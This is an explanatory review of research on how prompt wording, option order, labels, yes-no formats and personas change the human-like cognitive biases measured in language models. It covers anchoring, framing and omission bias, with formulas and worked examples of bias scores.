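# How prompt style changes the human cognitive biases measured in language models

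## How a human bias is measured in a language model

A cognitive bias is a systematic departure from a stated standard of rationality in judgment or choice, which psychologists have documented in experiments on people. Since about 2022, researchers have run the same experiments on large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. These models write text by predicting one small piece (a "token") at a time. They often answer much as people do, but the size of the measured bias, and sometimes its direction, depends on how the experimenter writes the prompt, the text the model receives before it answers.

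Showing that a prompt enlarges or shrinks a bias requires a numerical measure of that bias. The usual measures come from experiments on people, and two of them appear often.

### Two experiments on people

Anchoring is the tendency for an estimate to shift toward a number mentioned beforehand. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune to give their subjects a number between 0 and 100. The subjects said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then gave their own estimate. The median estimate was 25 in the group that received 10 and 45 in the group that received 65. The number was irrelevant to the question, so the two medians should have been about the same. Paying subjects for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

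The other experiment concerns the framing effect, in which people choose differently when equivalent options are described differently, for example as gains or as losses. In *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, Tversky and Kahneman (1981) asked students to imagine a disease that would probably kill 600 people, and to choose between two programmes against it. One group of 152 students read how many people each programme would save. The first would save 200 people for certain, and the second had a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and otherwise saved nobody. In this group, 72% chose the first programme. Another 155 students read about the same programmes in terms of deaths. With the first, 400 people would die for certain, and with the second there was a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22% of this group chose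 the first programme.

Someone who dislikes gambling with lives can rationally choose the sure option under both descriptions, and someone else can rationally gamble under both. But a preference should not reverse because the description changes, and a single answer cannot show whether it does. Finding a framing effect in a language model therefore requires comparing its answers to at least two prompts.

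### The first transfers to language models

The earliest attempts tested models that newer ones have long since replaced. Jones and Steinhardt (2022), in *Capturing Failures of Large Language Models via Human Cognitive Biases*, used human biases to guess how code-writing models might fail. When they put an irrelevant function before a programming problem, the share of problems that OpenAI's Codex solved fell from 32.9% to between 2.4% and 10.6%, depending on the function's last line. They also reported that GPT-3, a general-purpose model, shifted its answers toward anchors. Binz and Schulz (2023), in *Using cognitive psychology to understand GPT-3*, treated that model as a participant in a psychology experiment and found that it showed three of six biases people show when choosing between gambles, including framing.

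Shaki, Kraus and Wooldridge (2023), in *Cognitive Effects in Large Language Models*, found several human effects in a version of GPT-3 but no anchoring. For example, the model was more confident when comparing two animals that differed more in size, and it associated small numbers with "left" and large ones with "right". To test anchoring, the researchers had the model complete a line of code giving the length of a random string of symbols, which it could not already know. An earlier line set a variable to a small or a large number. The mean estimates were 41.5 after small numbers and 41.3 after large ones. In two other versions, which used the lengths of other strings as anchors, the estimates moved away from the anchor. The evidence against anchoring is weaker than these results suggest, because the model was not asked to compare the anchor with the unknown length, as Tversky and Kahneman's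 subjects were.

### From experiment to prompt

A chat model typically receives a system message with standing instructions and a user message with the task. *Understanding the Anchoring Effect of LLM with Synthetic Data* (Huang, Bie and colleagues, 2025) tested anchoring with a system message that told the model to answer concisely, use the units of the question, and never refuse (a refusal gives no estimate to measure). The task then followed the wheel-of-fortune procedure. The model first answered in one word whether the number of fjords in Norway was higher or lower than 2,500, then estimated the number in the same conversation.

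Where a psychologist might ask 150 people a question once each, an experimenter testing a language model asks it the same question many times in fresh conversations and treats the answers as the sample. How much the answers vary depends on the temperature, the setting that controls how much chance affects the choice of each token. At temperature 0 the model always takes the most likely token, so repeated runs give practically the same answer. At temperature 1 it picks tokens at random according to its unadjusted probabilities. Huang and colleagues ran each question 100 times per anchor at the models' default settings. Chandramouli and Gernand (2026), in *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models*, used temperature 1 and ran each version of a scenario 30 times. The large benchmark in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (Malberg, Poletukhin and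 colleagues, 2024) uses temperature 0 and gets its variety from a thousand different test cases per bias.

Running one model thirty times is not equivalent to testing thirty people, because the spread in the results reflects how much the model's answers to one particular text vary. Chandramouli and Gernand therefore warn that their error margins mainly cover variation between runs, not what would happen with new scenarios.

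Researchers then have to extract the model's choice or estimate from its reply. Chandramouli and Gernand asked for a single letter, A or B, and randomized which letter marked the safe option, so that a tendency to answer A would not be mistaken for caution. Malberg and colleagues let the model reason freely, then used a second prompt to extract the option it had chosen. They also reversed the order of the options in half the tests. Huang and colleagues used a small second model to extract the number from each reply, discarded the highest and lowest 15% of answers, and dropped any question with fewer than 30 usable answers in a group. These steps can change the result. In the benchmark by Malberg and colleagues, the smallest Llama model, with one billion parameters, gave no clear choice in 33% of cases and also had a surprisingly low average bias. They suspect that its answers had little reasoning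 behind them, so the low score may not reflect sound judgment.

A bias can also be measured without sampling answers. In *Anchors in the Machine*, Valencia-Clavijo (2025) gave six small open models the wheel question, once with the wheel on 10 and once with it on 65, and computed the probability each model assigned to every answer from 0% to 100%. The average of those answers, weighted by probability, replaces the median of a sample.

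Counting only a model's choices can miss a shift in its probabilities. *Are AI Decision Models Biased?* (2026) reports on Jev, a decision model that returns probabilities along with its choice. In the original version of a framing problem, Jev chose the certain option in all 500 runs under gain wording and in 485 of 500 under loss wording, a difference of 3 points. The probabilities shifted much more. In an edited version, loss wording lowered the probability of the risky option by an average of 10.7 points, the opposite of its effect on people.

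### Trigger and prompt style

In each of these tests one change separates two versions of the task and defines the bias under study. Call it the trigger. In the wheel experiment it is the number, 10 or 65. Everything else about how the task reaches the model is prompt style: the form of the question, the role assigned to the model, the instructions, the amount of detail, the answer format, the language. (Temperature is a setting and not part of the text, but a fair comparison has to hold it fixed too.)

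Malberg and colleagues designed their test to separate the trigger, which is the part of a prompt meant to elicit a bias, from the style. For each of 30 biases, they wrote a control template and a treatment template that differ only in the trigger. In one anchoring case, the model plays a marketing manager at a telecommunications company who must allocate a budget for promoting a new service on social media, and it picks one of eleven levels from 0% to 100%. The treatment version adds the trigger, which is the question "Do you intend to allocate more than 87% for this purpose?" The manager, the company and the eleven levels belong to the style and are the same in both versions.

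The benchmark combines the 30 pairs of templates with 200 management scenarios and has five cases for each combination, 30,000 in all. OpenAI's GPT-4o filled the gaps in the text. A manual check of 300 cases found three with flaws that might matter. The researchers ran the whole set on 20 models from eight developers. The benchmark covers the biases that management publications mention most often, so it is broad, but every result comes from a model playing a manager.

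Framing is the awkward case, because here the trigger is itself a wording. Changing "200 people will be saved" to "400 people will die" changes the trigger; changing "programme" to "plan" changes the style. The working rule is that a rewording belongs to the trigger if it alters whether outcomes appear as gains or as losses, and to the style if it leaves that alone. Someone has to check this sentence by sentence. Chandramouli and Gernand wrote two paraphrases of each scenario with the same numbers, options and frame, and separately a mirrored version with the same facts in the opposite frame. The mirrored versions were necessary, since in the original set the disease outbreak and the reserve fund always appeared as gains and the storm and the wildfire always as losses. With the originals alone, a model that was simply more careful with people than with municipal equipment would have seemed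 to show a framing effect. (By the same rule, the irrelevant function that Jones and Steinhardt put before their programming problems is not a framing trigger at all. It adds text, and redescribes nothing.)

Framing tests also lack a proper control condition. An anchoring test can leave out the anchor, but a framing test has to describe the outcome in some way. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026) compares the gain wording "80% chance of success" and the loss wording "20% chance of not succeeding" with a wording meant to be neutral. It treats the comparisons with the neutral version as secondary because that version still names the favourable outcome. A framing test therefore measures how much the model's answers differ between two wordings, but not which wording biased them.

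### Bias scores

A bias score measures how far a model's answers shift with the trigger, or how often they match the biased answer. Most of the scores researchers report are of four kinds.

For anchoring the standard measure is the anchoring index:

$$\text{anchoring index} = \frac{\text{median estimate after high anchor} - \text{median estimate after low anchor}}{\text{high anchor} - \text{low anchor}}$$

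The anchoring index is the difference between the estimates people give after a high anchor and after a low one, divided by the difference between the anchors. It is 0 if the anchor has no effect and 1 if estimates move as far as the anchors do. The wheel of fortune experiment gives (45 − 25)/(65 − 10), or about 0.36. The method comes from Jacowitz and Kahneman (1995), in *Measures of Anchoring in Estimation Tasks*. They collected estimates from a group that saw no anchor, then set the anchors at the 15th and 85th percentiles of those estimates so that "high" and "low" would be comparable across questions. Huang and colleagues put the usual human value at 0.4 to 0.6. In their tests, GPT-4o averaged 0.34 and the smaller GPT-4o-mini averaged 0.48.

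However, their version of the index drops the minus sign, so an estimate that moves away from the anchor also counts as anchored. When the anchor was an irrelevant number (a slot machine stopping on 114, before a question about a pelican's weight), they instead measured the average relative change between answers with and without the anchor, which also ignores direction.

Other studies calculate the index differently. *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026) takes the logarithm of every estimate and anchor before subtracting, so that doubling a small number counts as much as doubling a large one. For the medians from the wheel of fortune, this formula gives 0.31, compared with 0.36 for the ordinary index. The paper also computes the index separately for anchors from a random-number generator and for the same numbers attributed to a reliable source.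 Moving toward a figure from a reliable source is sensible, so a high index in the second case does not show the irrationality that a bias requires.

For the disease problem and its relatives the score is a difference between two proportions:

$$\text{framing difference} = P(\text{sure option} \mid \text{gain}) - P(\text{sure option} \mid \text{loss})$$

The framing score is the percentage of sure choices in the gain version minus the percentage in the loss version. It runs from −100 to 100 percentage points, and a positive score means the effect is in the same direction as in humans. Tversky and Kahneman's students score 72 − 22 = 50. Chandramouli and Gernand tested six models in November 2026 and found scores from 27 for Gemini 2.5 Flash to 79 for Llama 4 Maverick when the models saw only the scenario. Models with similar scores can behave differently. GPT-4.1 chose the sure option in 100%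 of gain versions and 38% of loss versions, a score of 62, while GPT-4o-mini chose it in 83% and 23%, a score of 60. A model can also have a clearly positive score without the reversal of majority preference that made the human experiment famous. Gemini 2.5 Flash chose the sure option most of the time under both wordings (97% and 70%).

When a task has an answer that is wrong by itself, a researcher can report the share of valid answers that are biased. In one well-known puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball. The tempting answer for the ball is 10 cents, but the correct answer is 5 cents. When Binz and Schulz gave GPT-3 this puzzle and its two companions, it gave the tempting answer to each, a share of three out of three. Guessing also produces "biased" answers, half the time if there are two options, which weakens this score. Where a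 problem had only two options, Binz and Schulz therefore added a third that was neither correct nor typical of people.

Malberg and colleagues needed one score that would serve for all 30 biases. Let $a_1$ be the answer to the control version and $a_2$ the answer to the treatment version, both on a numerical scale, and let $y_1$ and $y_2$ be reference values that the designers choose for each test. Then

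$$m = k \cdot \frac{|a_1 - y_1| - |a_2 - y_2|}{\max(|a_1 - y_1|,\ |a_2 - y_2|)}$$

where $k$ is +1 or −1 and keeps the direction consistent. In most tests the reference values are zero and the formula shrinks to $k(a_1 - a_2)/\max(a_1, a_2)$. The score runs from −1 to 1. Positive values mean a shift in the direction of the human bias, negative values the opposite shift, and 0 means that the trigger made no difference. Suppose, to invent a case, that the anchor is 87 and also serves as the reference value, and that a model allocates 30% without the anchor and 60% with it. The distances from the anchor are 57 and 27, so the score is (57 − 27)/57, about 0.53. Across the 20 models the average was 0.39 for anchoring and 0.41 for framing.

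Dividing by the larger distance makes tests on different scales comparable, but it can give shifts of different sizes the same score. With zero as the reference, a drop from 2 to 1 on a seven-point scale scores 0.5, and so does a drop from 6 to 3. Averages that ignore the sign can also mislead, because an absolute score goes up with erratic answers as well as with biased ones. Malberg and colleagues included a baseline that picked options at random. Its signed scores averaged about zero, as expected, but its average absolute score was 0.54, above the 0.32 to 0.41 range of the 20 models.

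### The style effect

The style effect is the change in a bias score when the prompt style changes and the trigger stays the same. Since the bias score usually is a difference already, the style effect is a difference of differences. The following figures are invented. An experimenter gives a model the disease problem in two styles, each with gain and with loss wording:

| | Sure option chosen, gain wording | Sure option chosen, loss wording | Bias score |
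|---|---|---|---|
| Style A | 90% | 40% | 50 points |
| Style B | 95% | 85% | 10 points |

The style effect of moving from A to B is 10 − 50 = −40 points. Calculating it requires all four percentages. An experimenter who tried only the loss wording would see the sure option rise from 40% to 85% and might conclude that style B makes the model cautious, but would learn nothing about framing. If the move had raised the sure option equally under both wordings, from 60% and 10% to 90% and 40%, the style effect would have been zero even though the answers had changed a great deal.

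In the invented example, the percentage for the gain wording could not rise much because it was already at 90%, and this affects how big the change in bias looks. For their gambling problems, Binz and Schulz compared odds (the chance of choosing an option divided by the chance of not choosing it) and took the logarithm of the ratio, which stretches differences near 0% and 100%. On that scale, the bias in the example falls by about half, from 2.6 under style A to 1.2 under style B, whereas in percentage points it falls by four fifths.

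In *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Weerasekara, Kamarthi and Isaacs (2026) do this kind of subtraction with the score from the Malberg benchmark, comparing prompts with and without an earlier message from the user. They subtract absolute scores so that a swing from a negative to a positive score does not count as a growing bias. Given how the random baseline scored, however, a style that only made a model's answers more erratic could appear to make the model more biased.

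Sampling error also weighs more heavily on a style effect than on a single bias score, because four percentages contribute to it instead of two. If the runs are independent, the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\sum_{i=1}^{4} \frac{p_i(1 - p_i)}{n}}$$

with $p_i$ the four proportions and $n$ the number of runs behind each. For the invented figures and 100 runs per cell, the 95% margin is about 14 points either side of −40. With 30 runs it is about 25 points, enough to find an effect of this size but hopeless for one of 10 points, which would take roughly 200 runs in every cell before the margin even excluded zero.

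## The form of the question: order, labels, yes or no, and equivalent wordings

People's answers are affected by features of a prompt that should make no difference, such as which of two options comes first, or whether an option has a letter or a symbol beside it. Survey researchers use the term "response-order bias" for a preference for an option because of its place in the list. The score for this bias is the share of answers that pick the first option. If each of the two options comes first equally often, an unbiased respondent scores 50%.

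### Order and labels in a similarity task

Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, measured response-order bias in GPT-4 under 32 prompt styles. In their first study the model received three sets of items, for example three sets of five countries, and answered whether the second or the third set was closer to the first. Brucks and Toubia filled the sets at random, so over many trials the second set should win as often as the third. They varied five features of the prompt:

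- The labels were letters (A, B, C) or symbols (#, %, *).
- The last two labels kept their usual order or swapped places.
- The last two sets kept their order or swapped places.
- The question asked which set was closer to the first, or which was farther from it.
- The prompt asked for an explanation, or told the model not to give one.

Combining these features in every possible way gives 2⁵ = 32 prompts for the same three sets. This design, called a full factorial, can separate the effect of each feature from their joint effects. With 30 trios of sets in each of six categories, there were 5,760 prompts. A June 2023 version of GPT-4, run at temperature 0, completed the task for 5,447 of them.

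GPT-4 chose the first option in 63.21% of cases. It also showed a label bias. Where the labels were letters, it chose B over C in 74.27% of cases, although each set carried each letter equally often. (When Brucks and Toubia put the question to GPT-4 directly, it answered that order and labels would not influence its choice.) Both biases depended on the rest of the prompt:

| Prompt style | First option chosen | B chosen over C |
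|---|---|---|
| Letters as labels | 53.55% | 74.27% |
| Symbols as labels | 73.35% | does not apply |
| "Closer" | 70.36% | 79.68% |
| "Farther" | 56.37% | 68.60% |
| No explanation | 67.87% | 78.76% |
| Explanation requested | 58.28% | 69.50% |

Using symbols instead of letters as labels nearly removed the label bias, with GPT-4 choosing % over * in 54.16% of cases. But GPT-4 also chose the first option 20 percentage points more often than with letters. Brucks and Toubia suggest that it relies more on order when the labels are weaker cues. We can estimate from their averages that, with letters, GPT-4 chose B about 78% of the time when B came first and about 71% when it came second. With symbols, it chose % about 78% of the time when % came first and about 31% when it came second.

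However, removing the letters may have exposed an existing preference for the first option without strengthening it. At temperature 0 a model always gives its most likely answer, so a stronger cue can completely hide a weaker one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the letter B adds 3 points to an option's score and first place adds 1. If the options are otherwise equal, B wins by 4 points when it comes first and by 2 when it comes second. The model always answers B, so if B comes first in half the trials, the model picks the first option exactly half the time and appears to have no response-order bias. Without the letters, the first option wins every time, although first place still adds only 1 point.

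Two cues can also favour the same answer. GPT-4's worst prompt used the labels A, B, C in that order and asked which set was closer. B was then both the favoured letter and the first option, and GPT-4 chose it in 91.67% of cases. Most people would write the question this way. Brucks and Toubia guess that "closer" made the bias worse either because B is closer to A in the alphabet and on the page, or because the more familiar question gets a less careful answer, but they tested neither explanation.

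The prompt that produced the most bias differed between models. Llama 3.1, from Meta, chose the first option in 58.14% of cases and B in 76.70%. With symbols as labels, it still favored one, choosing % in 76.73% of cases. When the prompt used symbols in their usual order and asked which set was closer, it chose % in 99.44%. GPT-3's response-order bias (53.16%) was weaker than GPT-4's, and asking for an explanation strengthened it, although the same request had weakened GPT-4's. Columbia Business School's press release, *No Matter the Question, ChatGPT wants to be First* (2025), describes a preference for the first option "regardless of how the prompt is written", but the study does not support that, because GPT-4 was close to even with letters as labels.

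If a model favours the first option because it has learned from human writing that people tend to put the better option first, telling it that the order is random should remove the bias. Brucks and Toubia tested this in a second study of 64,800 prompts, using single words in place of sets, only letters as labels, and only the "closer" wording. A third of the prompts ended with a statement that the user had randomized the order and the labels, a third with a statement that the user had chosen them, and a third with neither. The statements made little difference to GPT-4, which chose the first option in 63.82% of cases when told that the order was random and in 65.00% when told that the user had chosen it. Its preference for B hardly changed either. In Llama 3.1, both statements reversed the response-order bias, so that it favoured the second option. Pooling the answers to all 32 prompts had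 removed the imbalance in the first study.

### Yes or no

Prompts about moral questions have the same weakness. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) re-examined studies that compared models' moral judgments with people's. Renaming the options from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" changed the models' answers, and Oh and Demberg concluded that the earlier findings did not hold.

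Label and order effects can also arise in yes-or-no questions, because "yes" and "no" are labels and one of them comes first. Cheung, Maier and Lieder reported in 2025 that models often give the same answer when asked whether they approve of an action and whether they oppose it, a pattern called the yes-no bias. Haonan Huang (2026) investigated its source in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*. A single pair of questions cannot show whether a model that answers "no" to both favors the word "no", the place where "no" stands in the prompt, or the act of rejecting a proposal.

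Huang used twenty moral dilemmas, each with two courses of action. One course breaks a moral rule or sacrifices someone for the greater good, and the other keeps to the rule. Ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families, in 23 configurations with different amounts of reasoning, answered 1.35 million prompts in the summer of 2026. The design isolates four things:

- **Stance** is the model's view of the dilemma. The model rates how acceptable each course is, on several scales and in several wordings, and never answers yes or no. The average rating of one course minus that of the other gives a stance between −1 and 1.
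- **Word and position** come from asking the same question with "approve" and with "oppose", and offering the answers as "yes or no" and as "no or yes".
- **Verdict** is a preference for affirming or rejecting as such. To measure it, Huang replaced the words with letters, so that A meant yes and B meant no in half the prompts and the reverse in the other half, again in both orders and with both verbs.

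The bias score for one printed order can be written as

$$d = P(\text{yes} \mid \text{approve}) + P(\text{yes} \mid \text{oppose}) - 1$$

If the answers to "approve" and "oppose" are opposites, the two shares add up to 1 and the score is 0. A model that always answers "no" scores −1. With one score for prompts that print "yes" first and another for prompts that print "no" first, the split is exact:

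$$d_{\text{yes first}} = \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{yes first}} - d_{\text{no first}}\right)}_{\text{position}} + \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(d_{\text{yes first}} + d_{\text{no first}}\right)}_{\text{word}}$$

Claude Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning switched off had the largest score, −0.91, and answered "no" to almost everything. Of this score, −0.70 came from a preference for the word "no" and −0.21 from a preference for the option printed last, which was also "no". When "no" was printed first, the two preferences opposed each other and the score was −0.49. When the answer options were letters, the model had no detectable preference for rejecting (its score was +0.04, slightly toward affirming). Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the same pattern, but its score of −0.74 was split more evenly between word (−0.40) and position (−0.33). The Sonnet figures are less certain than they look, because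 only 43% of the planned groups of yes-no answers were complete.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the opposite pattern. Its yes-no score was −0.08, so an ordinary check would not have revealed a bias. But its verdict score was +0.42, which corresponds to affirming in about 71% of answers when consistent answers would give 50%. The result held when numerals or plus and minus signs replaced the letters. It is harder to interpret than the Claude result because preferences for a word and for a verdict both affect the answer to a yes-no question. Either Luna favors the word "no" enough to cancel its preference for affirming, or that preference appears only when a code replaces the word.

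In the main experiment, Huang reversed each question by changing one word, "approve" to "oppose". In the follow-up, each dilemma had two complete questions about opposite actions, so a yes to each endorsed a different course. Luna's verdict score with letters fell from +0.42 to +0.13, no longer distinguishable from zero, and a pull toward the word "no" appeared (from −0.03 to −0.29). In the two Claude models, the pull toward "no" became stronger. Luna's score of +0.42 therefore depends on how the question is reversed and cannot be treated as a fixed trait of the model.

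In Huang's study, the yes-no format often failed to record choices that the models made when they could say in their own words what they would do. Two separate judge models both found a definite choice in 97.5% of 23,035 of these free answers, and never read the same answer as opposite choices. The free answers also agreed well with the stance ratings (a median correlation of 0.87). This makes it hard to explain the models' "no" to both questions as neutrality, even though someone can neither approve of an action nor oppose it.

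The dilemmas themselves also affect how large a bias appears. Huang describes the probability of endorsing the first course as

$$p_{\pm} = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\theta \pm m}{s}\right), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here θ is the stance, m is how far the form of the question shifts it, and s is how gradually the model moves from one choice to the other. The plus sign applies to one form of the question and the minus sign to the other. In an invented example with m = 0.2 and s = 0.2, the two forms give 73% and 27% on a dilemma where the model is undecided (θ = 0), a gap of 46 points. Where the model leans strongly one way (θ = 0.9), they give 99.6% and 97%, so the bias almost disappears.

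A low score can therefore mean either that the word has little effect on a model or that the model's answers were too one-sided for an effect to show. GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning showed almost no pull toward either word even though it was close to undecided on 17 of 18 dilemmas, which is fair evidence that the word has little effect on its answers. Gemini 3 Flash also scored near zero, but it was close to undecided on only three dilemmas, so it could have a bias that other dilemmas would reveal.

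### Omission bias in paired framings

Omission bias is the tendency to judge harm from an action more harshly than equal harm from doing nothing. A single question cannot measure it, because a model that refuses to act may just prefer the outcome that inaction brings. Cheung, Maier and Lieder therefore presented each dilemma twice, with the consequences of inaction reversed, and found a stronger omission bias in models than in people. In *OMIT the Action*, Lee, Song and colleagues (2026) object that this finding rested on 13 pairs of stories and a few model families, and that the stories covered only one type of conflict, between good consequences and moral duties, so they built a set of 218 pairs.

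In one pair of questions, the model has hit a deer with a car, and the deer lies suffering on the road. In the action framing, the model must decide whether to have a friend, who knows how to kill the deer humanely, do so. In the omission framing, the friend is about to kill the deer, and the model must decide whether to stop the friend. "No" means doing nothing in both cases, but the deer goes on suffering in the first and dies quickly in the second. A model that answers "yes" to one question and "no" to the other is consistent about whether the deer should be killed. Two answers of "no" count as omission bias, and two answers of "yes" count as action bias.

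| Model | "No" to both | "Yes" to both | Consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% |

Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least omission bias of the eight models tested, but it recommended acting in both framings more than a fifth of the time. Llama 3.1 70B was more consistent. In all three model families where Lee and colleagues tested two sizes, the larger model had less omission bias.

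These percentages come from hard cases. Lee and colleagues selected the 218 pairs from a pool of 657. They had a model answer as five kinds of moral philosopher and kept the scenarios where at least two of these held consistent and opposite views. Omission bias averaged about 30% on the selected pairs and about 12% on the rest, so a rate from this test is weak evidence of how often a model would avoid acting on ordinary moral questions.

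A more serious problem is that "no" means doing nothing in both framings. The paired design controls for the outcome the model prefers, but not for a tendency to answer "no". A model that answered "no" to every question would score 100% for omission bias even if it had no preference between acting and not acting. Sonnet 4.5 came close to answering "no" every time in Huang's yes-no prompts. Lee and colleagues tested other models, so nobody can subtract this tendency from the omission bias they measured, but a version of the test in which "yes" sometimes meant doing nothing would separate the two. The framings also differ in more than who has to act, because stopping the friend means overruling someone who has already decided, and a person could reasonably hesitate to do that.

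### Two descriptions of one vote

The largest wording effect in this literature comes from a question about survival. In *Framing Effects in Independent-Agent Large Language Models*, Wang and Zhang (2026) asked 82 models from 11 families to choose between options A and B, using two wordings they regard as logically equivalent. Each model answered each wording 20 times at temperature 0.1. The models chose B in 4.3% of answers under one wording and 68.8% under the other.

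The first wording is about the individual and begins, "If you choose option A, you will survive." Someone who chooses B dies if "less than 50% of people choose Option B". The second is about the group. If more than half choose A, "those who chose Option B will die", and if more than half choose B, "everyone will survive".

Whether this is a framing effect depends on whether the two texts describe the same situation. Setting out what each one actually states gives the following:

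| Situation | Individual wording | Group wording |
|---|---|---|
| You choose A, most choose A | you survive | not stated |
| You choose A, most choose B | you survive | you survive |
| You choose B, most choose A | you die | you die |
| You choose B, most choose B | not stated | you survive |
| You choose A, exact tie | you survive | not stated |
| You choose B, exact tie | not stated | not stated |

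Wang and Zhang publish their own table, in which the two wordings match in every row, but the match relies on two assumptions they add. They assume that people who choose A survive when most others also choose A, and that a tie counts as a majority for B. The first assumption is natural, but the group wording doesn't include the second, though a tie hardly matters in a large population.

The gaps also fall in awkward places. The group wording leaves out that A is always safe, which is the best reason to choose A. The individual wording leaves out that a majority for B saves everyone, which is the best reason to choose B. In each case the models mostly avoided the option whose main advantage was missing from the text. A careful reader could work out the missing facts, but a model that answers with one letter and no reasoning may not. In an exploratory comparison, answers that came with visible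 reasoning chose B under the group wording in 25.4% of cases, against 81.1% for answers without it. (That difference may partly reflect which models produced the reasoning.)

Even if the description were complete, a different answer to the second wording could be rational. Choosing B is safe only if enough other people choose it, so the sensible choice depends on what the others are likely to do. If they all read the wording that presents B as the way to save everyone, more of them will probably choose it, which makes B less dangerous. The 64.5-point difference shows that the models are very sensitive to how this choice is described, but it does not show the kind of bias Tversky and Kahneman found, where the outcomes were identical and did not depend on other people's choices.

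The effect varied by model family. The three Mistral models went from never choosing B to always choosing it, while the three DeepSeek models went from choosing it 25% of the time to 35%, a difference that could be due to chance. The percentages count refusals and unclear replies as not choosing B. Claude models, for example, score 71% under the group wording, although none of their 200 usable answers was A. Leaving out unusable replies raises the overall figure for the group wording from 68.8% to 76.5%.

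### Wordings that influence people

Some differences in wording are known to influence people, so trying them on models is a more direct test of whether models respond as people do. Flusberg and Holmes (2024), in *Linguistic Framing in Large Language Models*, adapted a range of these differences for models, including changes in vocabulary, metaphor and grammar, and found only some of the human effects.

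The effect of describing something in positive or negative terms is among the human biases that carry over to language models. In *Do Large Language Models Show Decision Heuristics Similar to Humans?* (2023), GPT-3.5 rated a medicine's effectiveness from 1 to 7. It gave a 5 in all 11 trials with the positive description and a 4 in all 11 with the negative one. People averaged 5.2 and 4.6. The resemblance is real, but it rests on a single item, and 11 identical answers to the same text are little more evidence than one. The preprint *Large language models exhibit human-like sensitivity to framing manipulations* reports similar results for choices between a reward now and a reward later.

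In *Comparing the Framing Effect in Humans and LLMs on Naturally Occurring Texts*, Lior, Naccache and Stanovsky (2025) took 1,000 clearly positive or negative statements from Amazon reviews and had GPT-4 add a clause of the opposite kind, such as a complaint about quality after praise for the price. Five people and eleven models then judged whether each result was positive or negative overall. The models' judgments correlated with the human ones at 0.52 or above. People and every model except GPT-4o changed their verdict more often when a positive clause was added to a negative statement than when a negative clause was added to a positive one. However, the added clause gives new information, so taking it into account is not an error. The study shows that models and people weigh mixed reviews in similar ways, but not that they share a bias.

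Survey questions allow another comparison between models and people, because decades of research document how wording and answer order affect human respondents. Huang cites experiments by Tjuatja and colleagues (2024) and by Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025) among the evidence that the form of such questions also affects models' answers. This sensitivity is humanlike only if the same changes shift models' and people's answers in the same direction, and changes that don't affect people's answers don't affect models' answers either.

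The order effects above do poorly by that standard because they differ between models. In Huang's yes-no prompts, the Gemini models tended to choose the option printed first, while every Claude model with a sizeable position effect tended to choose the last. With other labels, the direction could change within a single model. If people have one typical response to the order of two options, most of these models cannot be reproducing it.

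Switching between gain and loss wordings shifts answers in a more consistent direction. *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* reports that the switch changed a model's recommendation (yes, uncertain or no) in 32.41% of 6,644 cases across seven models. Of these 2,153 changes, 1,301 were from "uncertain" under gain wording to "no" under loss wording, and another 681 were from "yes" to "uncertain". More than nine in ten changes were therefore one step toward caution under the loss wording, which mentioned failure.

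The size of such an effect still depends on the rest of the sentence. *FramingQA* (2026) tested open models of up to 70 billion parameters on questions about law, medicine and finance, and on instructions for simulated robots. Some models with moderate average accuracy had almost no consistency. They answered a question correctly and then failed when the framing changed, or when only the phrasing changed. Chandramouli and Gernand measured how rephrasing changes the gap between gain and loss versions of a scenario. When the scenarios came with extra information, the gap varied across wordings by 12 points or less in four of six models, by up to 20 points in Gemini 2.5 Flash, and by 35 to 48 points in GPT-4o-mini. The variation in GPT-4o-mini is nearly as large as the whole framing effect in Tversky and Kahneman's students.

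## Telling the model who it is: rational investor, ordinary person, personality

Many prompts begin by telling the model who it is. This role, or persona, is part of the prompt style because it does not change the question or its trigger. Talboy and Fuller (2023), in *Challenging the appearance of machine intelligence*, opened every test of ChatGPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Google's Bard by telling the model to "imagine you are a human without access to reference materials". The models showed several human biases. In the first round of testing, all of them switched programmes between the two versions of the disease problem. But we cannot tell whether pretending to be human contributed to these biases, because every prompt had the opener. Talboy and Fuller also used the opener to ask for an answer without qualifiers and to allow guesses, which might encourage a hasty answer in any role.

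### One sentence before sixteen questions

Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Economics of AI*, asked models the same questions with and without a role. They tested twelve models released between 2022 and 2024. From each of the GPT, Claude, Gemini and Llama families, they chose a large model, a smaller one of the same generation and an older one. Six of the sixteen questions concern preferences, such as how someone weighs gains, losses and delays. The other ten concern beliefs, such as whether someone allows for sample size or thinks tails is more likely after a run of heads. Each model answered each question 100 times at temperature 0.5.

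Every answer counted as rational, human-like (the error most people make) or neither. Rational answers about beliefs use probability correctly, and those about preferences follow expected utility theory. In that theory, a person values each possible outcome by the total wealth it leaves them with, weights that value by the outcome's probability, and picks the option with the highest sum.

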